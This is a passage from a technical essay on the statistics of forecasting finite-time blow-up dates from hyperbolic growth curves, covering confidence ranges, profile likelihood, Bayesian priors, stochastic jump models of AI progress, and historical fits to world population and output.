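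A valid method must therefore sometimes give an infinite range, and when growth is close to exponential it must do so about 95% of the time. Dufour shows that ruling out the exponential by assumption does not help, because a forecaster who is certain that k is positive, and hence that a blow-up is coming, still cannot rule out hyperbolas with k arbitrarily close to zero. The standard bootstrap, which estimates errors by resampling the data, also fails if it always gives finite ranges. A larger fixed number of readings does not remove the problem either. Hwang and Liu (1992) make this point in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* for a related family of models, in which the explanatory variable is itself measured with error.

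These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not imply that every published range is wrong. The usual methods work well when the curvature is many standard errors from zero. A forecaster can also get a finite range by using a prior that makes distant dates improbable, but the upper limit then depends on that prior.

Selective reporting is another problem. Suppose researchers ran the first example many times and published a date only when Fieller's range was finite. In the parabolic approximation, the range would be finite about one time in five, when noise had made the curvature look much larger than it was. The published estimates of T would typically be under three years, although the true value is five. If growth were actually exponential, every finite range would be wrong. Tsao (1998) showed that, under some conditions, reporting intervals only when they are finite can reduce their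 minimum coverage to zero, and confirmed this for Fieller's sets.

### Profile likelihood

Fieller's method works on the parabola. To use the whole hyperbola, a researcher can fix a blow-up date, find the values of m and C that fit best, record how good the fit is, and repeat for other dates. The quality of the best fit as a function of the date is the profile likelihood. It is easy to compute because, once the date is fixed, log y is a straight line in log(t_c − t) with slope −m.

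The table shows this for the first example, with every reading exactly on the true curve. A date's relative likelihood is the probability of those readings under that date, divided by their probability under the best-fitting date.

| Blow-up, years after mid-record | Best m | m/T, per year | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.53 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.76 | 0.68 |
| 5 (true) | 9.25 | 1.85 | 1 |
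| 10 | 18.8 | 1.88 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 37.8 | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| never (exponential) | no finite value | 1.89 | 0.52 |

A blow-up 3 years after mid-record and one 20 years after it fit equally well. From the first fit to the second, m increases sevenfold, but m/T changes by only about 7%. Hyperbolas fitted to METR's time horizons show the same trade-off. Even under an exponential, which never blows up, the data are about half as likely as under the true curve. The best-fitting exponential's largest error is 0.30 in the logarithm. It occurs at the last reading, where the noise is 0.5.

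A 95% confidence range includes every date with a relative likelihood above about 0.15. Here it runs from 2.2 years to infinity. The parabola gave a lower end of 1.8 years because it leaves out the steep final rise that would have appeared in the readings if the blow-up were that close. The approximation matters little at the late end, where both methods give no upper limit.

*On structural and practical identifiability* (2021), by Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, uses profiles like this one to separate two reasons why a parameter may be impossible to estimate. A parameter is structurally unidentifiable if adjusting the other parameters can exactly offset a change in it, so that the model's output stays the same. *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2018), by Raman, Anderson and Papachristodoulou, gives the example of a damped spring. Doubling the spring's mass, damping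 and stiffness together doesn't change its motion, so no recording of the motion, however accurate, can determine all three. The profile of a structurally unidentifiable parameter is completely flat.

The blow-up date does not have this problem, because two hyperbolas with different dates always differ somewhat, so perfect readings would determine g, k and therefore T. But the date in the example is practically non-identifiable, meaning that the available data give it no finite bound on at least one side. Its profile falls steeply towards early dates but levels off at 0.52 towards late ones. *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, a 2012 paper on the same methods, describes such a plateau as the mark of practical non-identifiability.

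Practical unidentifiability depends on the data as well as the model. In the record closer to the blow-up, with its midpoint 2.5 years before it, the same hyperbola and noise gave a range of 2.0 to 3.6 years. Wieland and colleagues warn that standard errors computed from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak can miss the problem entirely. The width of the peak in the table would, by itself, give a finite range much like the 5 plus or minus 9 years above, because the plateau is visible only further from the peak.

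Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) apply this approach directly to t_c for financial bubbles in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, having found earlier estimates of t_c "in general quite unstable". (Their m is an exponent in a formula for the logarithm of the price, so it is not the m used here.) They note that a plain profile often gives biased estimates. Averaging over the other parameters instead requires a prior for them. Their modified profile corrects for the uncertainty in the other parameters without a prior.

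### Straight lines and weights

In the simple hyperbola, 1/y falls to zero in a straight line, so a much simpler method is to plot 1/y against time, fit a straight line and extend it to zero. The date at which the line reaches zero is again a ratio, the line's height at t = 0 divided by the rate at which it falls. But when y is clearly growing, 1/y is clearly falling, so the denominator is well away from zero and the range for the date is finite and often narrow.

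The difficulty disappears because the straight line assumes m = 1. Fixing m puts g in the denominator in place of k, and in the example g is about 13 standard errors from zero, while k is only about one. Plotting y^(−e) with some other e has the same effect. Several values of e can make the plot look nearly straight, and each line reaches zero on a different date.

Even an exact exponential gives a date this way. If y doubles every year through 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 1/y falls through 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A line through the last two points reaches zero one year after the last reading, and a line drawn next year will again reach zero one year ahead. In the 15-reading example, the tangent to the true curve of 1/y at the last reading reaches zero after four and a half months, but the blow-up is 3.5 years away.

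An ordinary least-squares line through all 15 values of 1/y does even worse. With error-free readings, it reaches zero about eight months before the last reading. The error would be obvious on a plot, but it shows how much the scale of the fit matters. The quantity grows about 300-fold over the record, so the first value of 1/y is about 300 times the last. Least squares gives errors of the same size equal weight wherever they occur, so the early readings largely determine the line.

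Fitting y itself, rather than log y, makes errors in later readings count more. A 10% error in the last reading is about 300 times as large in absolute terms as a 10% error in the first. Least squares squares these errors, so the last three readings carry about 95% of the total weight. The fit therefore relies mostly on a few months of data and discards most of the evidence about curvature. On the log scale, equal percentage errors count equally across the whole record.

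An unweighted fit should use the log scale if the measurement errors are a constant percentage of the quantity, as in the example, and the raw scale if they are the same absolute size at every date. A straight-line fit to 1/y can correct for constant percentage errors by weighting each squared residual by y², but it still assumes that m is 1.

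## What a posterior for the date looks like

In the 15-reading example, the 95% confidence range for the blow-up date began 2.2 years after mid-record and had no upper end. A Bayesian forecaster with the same readings has to spread a total probability of 1 over the possible dates, and so must decide how much to assign to late ones. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In that example the likelihood levels off at 0.52 of its peak for late dates, so the posterior for those dates has the same shape as the prior.

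### Flat priors on the date

A flat prior, which gives every year the same probability, is one way to express having no opinion. Suppose the forecaster knows that the growth rate g is 1.85 a year, so that only T, the time from mid-record to the blow-up, is unknown. With a flat prior on T, the posterior curve peaks at 5 years, then falls and levels off at about half its peak height. The area under the curve is therefore infinite and can't be rescaled to a total probability of 1. Statisticians call such a posterior improper. It has no median, and it can't be used to calculate, for example, the probability of a blow-up within ten years.

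The usual fix is to set a latest possible date. The table shows the posterior median of T, in years, for three such limits and three priors. A prior flat in log T gives the years from 5 to 10 the same probability as the years from 50 to 100. A prior flat in 1/T favours early dates much more strongly.

| Latest date allowed | Flat in T | Flat in log T | Flat in 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 46 | 12 | 4.8 |
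| 1,000 years | 490 | 28 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 years | 5,000 | 76 | 4.9 |

All nine medians come from the same readings. In the first column, the median is about half the limit the forecaster chose. Even with the 100-year limit, about three-quarters of the probability lies beyond 20 years, although the best fit is at 5 years. The medians in the second column depend less on the limit, but the posterior is also improper without one. Only the third column's median approaches a fixed value as the limit increases.

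*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* gives a real example of the first column's problem, in a model of how cells take up the hormone erythropoietin. The likelihood for one parameter had a plateau, so the researchers restricted the parameter to values between 10^−5 and 10^5, with a flat prior on its logarithm. The best fit was about 0.016, but most of the posterior lay above 1, on the plateau. When they added more measurements, the plateau disappeared and the posterior concentrated near the original best fit. *Objective Bayesian analysis for spatial Student-t regression models* (2020) describes the same difficulty with a parameter in spatial statistics. A bounded or vague prior makes the posterior proper, but the results often depend heavily on the prior's bounds or settings.

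An improper posterior is easy to overlook because researchers usually explore a posterior by drawing a long sequence of random samples from it, and a finite run always returns finite dates with a median. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) lists the warning signs as samples that fail to converge and posteriors that are very wide or have several peaks.

A published proof that a posterior is proper can also be wrong. Student's t distribution is a bell curve with heavy tails, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are. A 2008 paper stated that a standard default prior gave a proper posterior for regression with Student-t errors. *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors* (2013) showed that the proof relied on a theorem that did not cover this prior, and that the posterior was improper. The cause was the posterior's behavior at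 very small degrees of freedom, not a plateau at large ones.

### Priors on the exponent and the 1/t tail

The third column of the table amounts to a flat prior on the feedback exponent e. Since 1/T = e g and g is known, a prior that is flat in 1/T is also flat in e. The limit hardly matters here because all dates beyond 100 years correspond to exponents between 0 and about 0.005.

Student's t becomes the normal distribution as its degrees of freedom go to infinity, much as a hyperbola becomes an exponential when its blow-up date recedes. In *Robust Regression with Student's T*, Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore work with the reciprocal of the degrees of freedom, which is zero for the normal distribution. They also give the rule for converting a prior. If a quantity ν has prior density p(ν), its reciprocal ω has density p(1/ω)/ω².

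Applied to the blow-up date, the rule turns a flat prior on T into a density for e proportional to 1/e². Exponents between 0.01 and 0.02 then get 50 times as much prior probability as exponents between 0.5 and 1. Few people would choose this prior deliberately, but someone fitting C (t_c − t)^(−m) could easily choose it by accident by putting a flat prior on m. When g is known, T = m/g, so a flat prior on m is also a flat prior on T.

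Now suppose that the forecaster's distribution for e has some positive density p(0) at e = 0, with no jump there. This is a mild condition. It says only that slightly positive exponents are about as plausible as zero or slightly negative ones. The probability of a long wait then follows from T = 1/(e g). The wait exceeds a time t exactly when

0 < e < 1/(g t)

For large t this is a narrow strip next to zero. Its probability is approximately its width multiplied by the density there, or p(0)/(g t). To get the probability given that a blow-up happens at all, divide by the probability that e is positive:

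P(T > t, given e > 0) ≈ c/t, where c = p(0)/(g P(e > 0))

Doubling t therefore only halves the chance of waiting at least that long. In a normal distribution, doubling the distance from the mean soon cuts the tail probability by a factor of thousands.

To illustrate this for AI research, Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm is normally distributed) to one of the uncertainty ranges that Chan and colleagues report for the returns to research. They fix the growth rate at the equivalent of one doubling in 4.5 months. On these assumptions, the probability of a blow-up is 74%. If one happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. A wait that exceeds five years therefore has about an even chance of exceeding ten. The constant c is 8.67 months, which puts the chance of a wait longer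 than a century at about 0.7%.

All these waits assume that a blow-up occurs. If the other 26% of cases count as infinite waits, the median rises to about 27 months and the 75th percentile is infinite. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers check their calculation under the chosen prior and do not validate the prior or the range behind it. Another range in Chan and colleagues' paper is higher and lies entirely on the side where growth accelerates. The same calculation with that range gives a median wait of about 7 months and about a 1% chance of waiting more than ten years.

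### Why the mean is infinite

In Li and colleagues' illustration, the median wait is 17.3 months but the mean is infinite, even though every case included has a finite date. Half of the probability lies below the median, so the median is the same whether the longest waits last a decade or a million years. The mean depends on the length of every wait, so very long waits can make it infinite even if they are improbable.

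If waits above some cap are counted as equal to the cap, the mean wait is about 31 months with a cap of 10 years, 51 months with a cap of 100 years and 71 months with a cap of 1,000 years. Each tenfold increase in the cap adds about 20 months, because waits ten times as long are only ten times less likely, so the mean grows without limit as the cap rises. An average of simulated dates is always finite, but it tends to get later as more simulations are run. An "expected date" from a model like this therefore depends on the cap or the number of simulation runs.

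The median and other percentiles do exist, but intervals built from them lack the guaranteed coverage of a confidence interval. With a flat prior on e, the 15 readings give a 95% credible interval from about 2.3 to 64 years, while the confidence range for the same readings has no upper end. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023) points out that intervals built from posterior percentiles are always finite, so Gleser and Hwang's theorem rules out guaranteed coverage for them in ratio problems. Such intervals would nearly always miss a blow-up 500 years away. A forecaster who judged such dates improbable from the start may accept that, but the upper end of 64 years then comes largely from that judgement.

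### Fixing the exponent

If the exponent is fixed, the posterior for T is narrow and has no long tail, because the error in T then comes only from the error in g. This happened in the earlier fits with m fixed at 5, 9.25 or 20. Fixing the exponent is equivalent to using a prior that puts all its probability on one value.

A much weaker assumption can also remove the tail. If the forecaster rules out exponents below 0.1, perhaps because feedback that weak seems hardly worth modelling, T cannot exceed 1/(0.1 g), which is 65 months at the growth rate in Li and colleagues' illustration. In that illustration, the cutoff discards the 14% of explosive cases with later dates. The posterior then has a firm upper limit and a finite mean because of the assumption, not the data.

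A prior whose density falls gradually to zero as e does lies between these choices. If the density is proportional to e near zero, the probability of waiting longer than t falls as 1/t² for large t, and the mean wait is finite. But this prior makes growth very close to exponential especially unlikely, and a record too noisy to distinguish the curve from an exponential can't be used to test that assumption.

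### How the posterior narrows

Better data can reduce the influence of the prior. In the later record from the same hyperbola, the midpoint of the data is 2.5 years before the blow-up, and the curvature stands out from the noise. The likelihood still levels off for late dates, but at only about one four-millionth of its peak. With a flat prior on T and a limit of 10,000 years, the late dates now hold well under 1% of the probability. The posterior is still improper without a limit, but the choice of limit makes little difference unless it allows dates millions of years away.

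The 1/t tail remains in the same formal sense. With a flat prior on e, the probability of a blow-up more than 100 years after mid-record drops from about 1.6% in the first record to less than one in ten million in the second. The prior is the same in both cases, but the second record's likelihood is almost zero near e = 0, which leaves very little posterior probability there.

Filimonov and colleagues estimated the critical time in artificial price series where the true date was known. With fewer than 150 time steps to go, the estimates were still very uncertain. Later, the likelihood peaks from records of different lengths clustered around the true date, and the range of estimates narrowed. It became extremely narrow only after the date had passed.

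Before that stage, small changes in the data can shift the estimated date a lot. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010) calls t_c a "sloppy" parameter for this reason, but cautions that the size of these shifts doesn't necessarily show how uncertain the date is. It recommends Bayesian estimation, which is good advice when the likelihood falls on both sides of its peak. Where the likelihood is nearly flat, the posterior will mostly reflect the forecaster's prior.

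### Random timing with known parameters

So far, the date has been uncertain only because we don't know e and g exactly. A forecaster who did could calculate it from the growth law. But progress may also depend on chance, such as when someone happens to find the next good idea. Roodman's model of world output includes random growth for a similar reason. More data can reduce uncertainty about the parameters, but it can't reveal how future chance events will turn out.

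Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with a series of jumps. Each improvement multiplies y by a fixed factor, such as 1.01 for a 1% improvement or 2 for a doubling. The wait between improvements is random and follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of an improvement in the next day doesn't depend on how long the wait has already lasted. The average rate of improvements is proportional to y^e, so each improvement shortens the average wait for the next.

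For doublings with e = 0.39, the average waits are the doubling times already worked out, which start at 4.5 months and add up to 19 months. Any single wait can differ greatly from its average, and the first has a 5% chance of exceeding 13.5 months. The first wait accounts for about 42% of the variance in the blow-up date, and each later wait contributes less because it is shorter on average.

Li and colleagues calculate the exact distribution of the blow-up time for four sizes of improvement. All four start with the same average growth in the logarithm of y.

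| Size of each improvement | Average first wait | Mean time to blow-up, months | 5% to 95% range, months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | negligible |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 4.5 months | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 15 months | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

With many small improvements, long and short waits average out and the blow-up date stays close to the smooth curve's 16.65 months, but with a few large ones, the date depends on how long the first few happen to take. Large improvements also make an early blow-up more likely in this table, though Li and colleagues note that this depends on how they matched the starting growth. If the improvements vary in size, the date is even less predictable for the same average time to blow-up, measured in units of the current average wait.

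These ranges are wide, but the distributions behind them do not have a 1/t tail. With doublings and a known exponent of 0.39, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 1 in 7,000. In the earlier illustration, where the exponent was uncertain and the timing was not random, that chance was 15%. The probability of a very long wait comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the exponent.

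In this model, the blow-up is certain if e is positive and impossible if e is zero or negative, regardless of randomness. By contrast, *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) finds that strong enough random deviations from the trend may prevent a singularity that the smooth version of the model would reach. Li and colleagues get a certain blow-up partly because they allow improvements but no setbacks, and they state that their result does not extend to negative shocks.

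### Uncertainty that shrinks only with the time left

Being closer to the blow-up does not help with this kind of uncertainty the way it does with unknown parameters. After any improvement, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, with every average wait shortened by the same factor. The remaining time divided by the current average wait therefore always has the same distribution.

With doublings, for example, the remaining time at the start has a mean of 19 months and a 5% to 95% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. After five doublings, the average wait for the next one is down to 1.2 months, and the remaining time has a mean of 4.9 months and a range of 2.5 to 8.3. The range is now about a quarter as wide in months, but the standard deviation stays at 37% of the mean throughout. No forecast can have a smaller typical error than this, even from someone who knows every parameter and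 has watched every improvement arrive.

Until an improvement arrives, the expected remaining time stays the same, so the expected blow-up date moves one day later every day. Each arrival immediately moves the date earlier, by 4.5 months for the first doubling.

For this reason, Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. Suppose a response takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready before the blow-up with 95% probability. In the model with doublings, preparation has to begin while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. The example starts at 4.5 months, which is too late for that level of confidence. The calculation assumes that the model and its parameters are known, so a planner who is unsure of e would also have to allow for that uncertainty.

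### Telling acceleration from steady growth

The same staircase can be used to study how soon an observer could notice that growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues compare exponential growth, in which the average wait between improvements stays constant, with accelerating growth, in which each average wait is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. An observer records a set number of waits and then chooses between the two. The researchers calculate the smallest number of waits needed to keep the chances of a false alarm and of a missed acceleration each at 5% or less.

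| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth in y by then | Average time taken, months | Mean time left, months | 5% to 95% range of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If progress comes in 1% steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration with about 10 months left. If it comes in doublings, only about 1.7 months remain, and by then growth is already 11 times as fast as at the start. Li and colleagues call these figures illustrations of their theorems, not forecasts of AI development.

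Let ℓ = e log(1 + h), where h is the size of a step, so 0.01 for 1%. Each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, so after k improvements it has drifted by kℓ, and the next wait adds evidence roughly proportional to the square of that drift. Over n waits the evidence adds up to about ℓ²n³/3. When the steps are small, the number of improvements needed to reach a fixed standard of evidence is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), and for 5% errors it is about 3.2 ℓ^(−2/3). Making the steps 100 times smaller multiplies the number needed by only about 22, and since each step then takes about a hundredth of the time, the decision comes much sooner.

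This looks far more hopeful than the 15 noisy readings, which left the date without an upper limit after the quantity had grown about 300-fold. The difference comes from how much the observer knows, because Li and colleagues designed the test to be as favourable as possible. Their observer sees every improvement and its arrival time without error, and the record starts where the acceleration would start. The observer also knows in advance the initial rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed things up if growth were accelerating.

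Weakening these assumptions makes the test harder. If the initial rate is unknown, Li and colleagues' calculations suggest, without a full proof, that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. For 1% steps that would be roughly 206, with about 7.5 months left instead of 10. The test also allows only one decision, after a number of improvements fixed beforehand. Someone who checks after every improvement has more chances of a false alarm, so they need a stricter standard.

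Not knowing the amount of acceleration is a much bigger problem. If ℓ could be any positive number, no fixed number of waits is enough to detect it reliably. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will miss sufficiently slight accelerations about 95% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases. This is the same problem as in the exponential limit, and it remains even with perfect records. To guarantee a better detection rate, the observer first has to choose the smallest acceleration worth detecting.

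Counting the improvements would also be difficult in practice. The size of a step has no direct counterpart in real data, and merging several small ideas into one large one changes the distribution of the waits. Li and colleagues mention OpenAI's release, on 6 October 2026, of 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal AI model and grouped into 372 families of related results. An observer would have to decide whether to count the release as 722 improvements, 372 or some much smaller number, and all of them would have the same arrival date.

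## Dates fitted to world population and world output

Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to thousands of years of human history. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used one such fit in *Doomsday* to predict that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In October 2026, Li and colleagues noted that the date was a month away and that population was still finite. Their 1960 predecessors' curve gives a population of about two trillion a month before the predicted date.

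### The 1960 fit

Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, argued that people, by contrast, can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They therefore made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population, dy/dt = a y^(1+e), and estimated the exponent from data.

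They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copied from one another. A least-squares fit of y = C (t_c − t)^(−m) gave

t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.50, m = 0.990 ± 0.009, C = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11

Since e = 1/m is about 1.01, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The curve's population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the blow-up date. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The 0.87 in the date is the fraction of the year passed by 13 November. That day appeared in the paper's title and, two weeks later, in the Science News headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), although the fit was uncertain by years.

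The table compares this curve with the population series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Growth rates for the actual population cover the year ending on the date shown.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Curve's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
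| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.27 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.87 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.62 | 13% | 1.1% |

The mathematician James Serrin revisited the prediction in 1975, when population was 13% above the curve on these figures. The forecast looked too cautious, if anything, but the growth rate had already peaked. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968, and Johansen and Sornette date it to 1970. By 1975 the actual rate had fallen below the curve's, and it has stayed below since.

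The population itself did not show the change until about 25 years after growth peaked. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes population as still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway between the prediction and the predicted date. In Roodman's series, population was almost exactly on the curve that year, with 5.60 billion people against a predicted 5.64 billion.

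### What the stated error measured

The population fit gives the date an upper limit, with a stated error of only 5.5 years, whereas the 15-reading example gave no upper limit. The population record contains much more curvature. Along the fitted curve, the growth rate rises from 0.05% a year at the time of Christ to 1.4% in 1958, and an exponential, whose growth rate is constant, cannot produce a change that large.

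The size of the error is also plausible. Moving the blow-up 5.5 years later, with m and C unchanged, lowers the curve's value for 1958 by about 7%, about the same as the typical scatter of the estimates. The error therefore reflects how far the date can move before the curve stops fitting the recent data.

It does not allow for a change in the growth law, and the growth law did change. According to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The scatter of the 24 estimates could not have measured the risk of such a fall. The estimates may also have been less independent than they looked. Roodman says that population historians have repeatedly copied, adjusted and extended one another's figures, so close agreement among the estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate.

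Von Foerster and colleagues supported their forecast by calculating how accurately earlier rulers could have made it. Given the equation and the population evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have dated the blow-up to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster and colleagues put their own accuracy at about 10 years. These errors shrink from about a quarter of the remaining time to about a seventh, as we would expect as a real singularity approaches. However, the calculation assumes that each ruler already had the equation. It shows that the equation described the past well, but the forecast also required it to hold for the next 66 years.

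### Kremer's mechanism and test

The 1960 paper gave only a loose reason for growth to rise with population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the relationship from two assumptions. The first is that more people produce more new ideas, which everyone can use. The second, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until it uses up any increase in income. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, explains that under Malthus's assumption population can grow only if technology improves.

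The second assumption lets population stand in for technology, for which there are no measurements from the ancient world. If each person produces new ideas at the same rate, the growth rate is proportional to population, which again gives the simple hyperbola, with e = 1.

Kremer tested this law directly, using population estimates going back a million years. He compared the growth rate between successive estimates with the population at the start of each interval. Roodman reports two of Kremer's estimates of e, 1.03 and 1.22, the second with a standard error of 0.11. The second used data only up to 1960, so it excluded the worldwide fall in fertility that began soon afterward and made the 1960 forecast wrong.

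Kremer also compared societies with no possible technological contact with each other. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because it does not depend on fitting a curve to one global series. It is much weaker evidence for the date, because a positive link between population and innovation is compatible with many values of e, and even with growth that never blows up.

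The model that Kremer adapted had no singularity. According to Roodman, the demographer Ronald Lee combined the same two assumptions in 1988, using equations whose solutions are double exponentials. Kremer's version can reach infinity because he chose a different mathematical form for the relationships.

### A later date for the same population

With 40 more years of data, Johansen and Sornette estimated later blow-up dates. They first fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and fitted the rest of the curve to population from year 0 to 1998. All three curves captured the acceleration. The curves with later dates fitted recent population better and ancient population worse, so the preferred date depended partly on whether the recent or ancient data mattered more.

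A fit that let the date vary gave 2078 and m = 1.9, or e of about 0.53. The exponent m was nearly double the 0.99 fitted in 1960, which shows the usual trade-off, where a larger exponent offsets a later date. In 1958, the last year of the data used in 1960, the old curve's growth rate was 0.99/69, or 1.4% a year, and the new curve's was 1.9/120, or 1.6%. These rates are almost the same, but the curves blow up 51 years apart.

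Johansen and Sornette judged that simple power-law fits left the date very uncertain. They got their main estimate, 2052 ± 10 for both population and the economy, by adding oscillations around the curve, a method also used to date market crashes. They knew that population growth had peaked about 80 years before this date. They interpreted the peak as the start of the transition, in which the limits of a finite world smooth out the singularity, and noted that 80 years is only about 4% of the period they studied. That is a reasonable view of a 2,000-year pattern, but it makes the date hard to test. If growth can turn 80 years early and still count as agreement, the ±10 years is no longer a margin of error for any observable event.

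They fitted the hyperbola to the logarithm of world output, to reduce the effect of inflation and to focus on relative changes. This implies a different growth law. If log y follows a hyperbola, y grows according to f(y) = a y (log y)^(1+e), like the squared-logarithm rule whose solution outgrew every ordinary hyperbola. The exponent from this fit therefore cannot be compared with one fitted to output itself. Without an added constant, the fit also depends on the currency unit, because switching from dollars to thousands of dollars subtracts a constant from every logarithm.

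### Roodman's random growth model

Roodman chose economic output over population because it may better measure a society's capacity to innovate, especially now that richer countries no longer have more children. He also wanted a model in which chance events such as plagues could change the later course of growth, instead of a smooth curve with errors scattered around it.

In the notation used here, his equation is

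dy = (a y^(1+e) + δ y) dt + σ √(y · y^(1+e)) dW

The first term is the usual feedback. The second allows for steady losses, such as decay or forgotten knowledge, when δ is negative. In the third, dW is a random shock at each instant, and σ scales it. A bad shock makes y smaller, which slows its later growth, so one disaster can delay the blow-up by centuries.

Roodman chose this form of randomness because the resulting model can be solved exactly. In the smooth model, y^(−e) falls to zero along a straight line. With shocks it follows an irregular path, and y becomes infinite if the path reaches zero. Roodman used existing formulas from finance for such paths to calculate the probability of each historical observation given the one before. The drawback is that e determines how both growth and the shocks rise with y, so the two cannot vary separately.

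Roodman's main series of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, starts in 10,000 BCE, when an estimated 4 million people, each with a subsistence income of $400, produced $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion. Estimates of income per person exist for years 1 and 1000 and for various dates from 1500 onwards. For most other early dates, Roodman assumed that income had risen and fallen with population. He gave the ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

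He fitted the model to four versions of the data. The last column of the table, calculated from his estimates, gives the average growth rate the fitted model predicts for an economy the size of 2019's.

| Data begin | Data after 1950 | e (standard error) | Median blow-up year (standard error) | Expected growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 5% |
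| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 8% |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4% |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 7% |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version because the earliest figures come from before modern language, when ideas presumably spread much more slowly, and because annual data contain short-term booms and recessions that may hide the long-term feedback. Both reasons are sensible, but the choice between annual and ten-yearly data alone moves the median by 26 years. The four medians span 32 years, and the standard errors do not include the uncertainty about which version to use.

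In every version, e is more than ten standard errors from zero, so very weak feedback is not a serious possibility within the model. Given output in 2019, the preferred fit puts the probability that growth never blows up at about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the equation holds forever. With the million-year data, the same model gives our ancestors a 98% chance of never reaching an explosion, which Roodman takes partly as a sign that the model leaves out too much.

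The preferred fit is usually summarized as 2047 plus or minus 16 years, which is also easy to misread. The 16 years are twice the standard error of the median blow-up date, so they reflect uncertainty about the parameters but not the random variation of individual histories around the median. Even if the fitted parameters were exactly right, the model's formula would give a 95% range of about 2038 to 2062 for the blow-up date. A full forecast has to combine both kinds of uncertainty.

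The last column of the table raises a bigger concern. Expected growth for 2019 under the preferred model is about 7% a year, but actual growth in Roodman's data was 2.9%. In his model, expected growth depends only on the current size of the economy, so a run of slow decades is treated as chance and does not lower the forecast. The model also implies random shocks of around 10% a year for an economy this large. Between 2000 and 2019, actual annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 5.8%, which is far too steady for shocks of that size.

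### Predictions for periods left out of the fit

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE and found that actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weaker support for the model than it appears, because he had fitted the model to the same data and the simulated histories vary enormously. In a smaller set of 20, one blows up by 3000 BCE and others have not blown up by 5000 CE.

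A stricter test uses only the data available before each observation. To predict output in 1820, for example, Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outputs. He repeated this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, with no pattern from one date to the next.

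The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. The model underestimated nineteenth-century growth even after its data included the early industrial revolution. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to its predictions. Errors that persist in one direction for decades suggest that the growth law itself changes over time, or that growth depends on its past in ways the model omits.

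These tests check predictions of the size of the economy one observation ahead, which in recent decades means about ten years. They cannot directly test a blow-up date that has not arrived. But if a model has overestimated growth at each recent step, its date is probably too early, unless growth soon returns to the model's faster path.

### How much the ancient data matter

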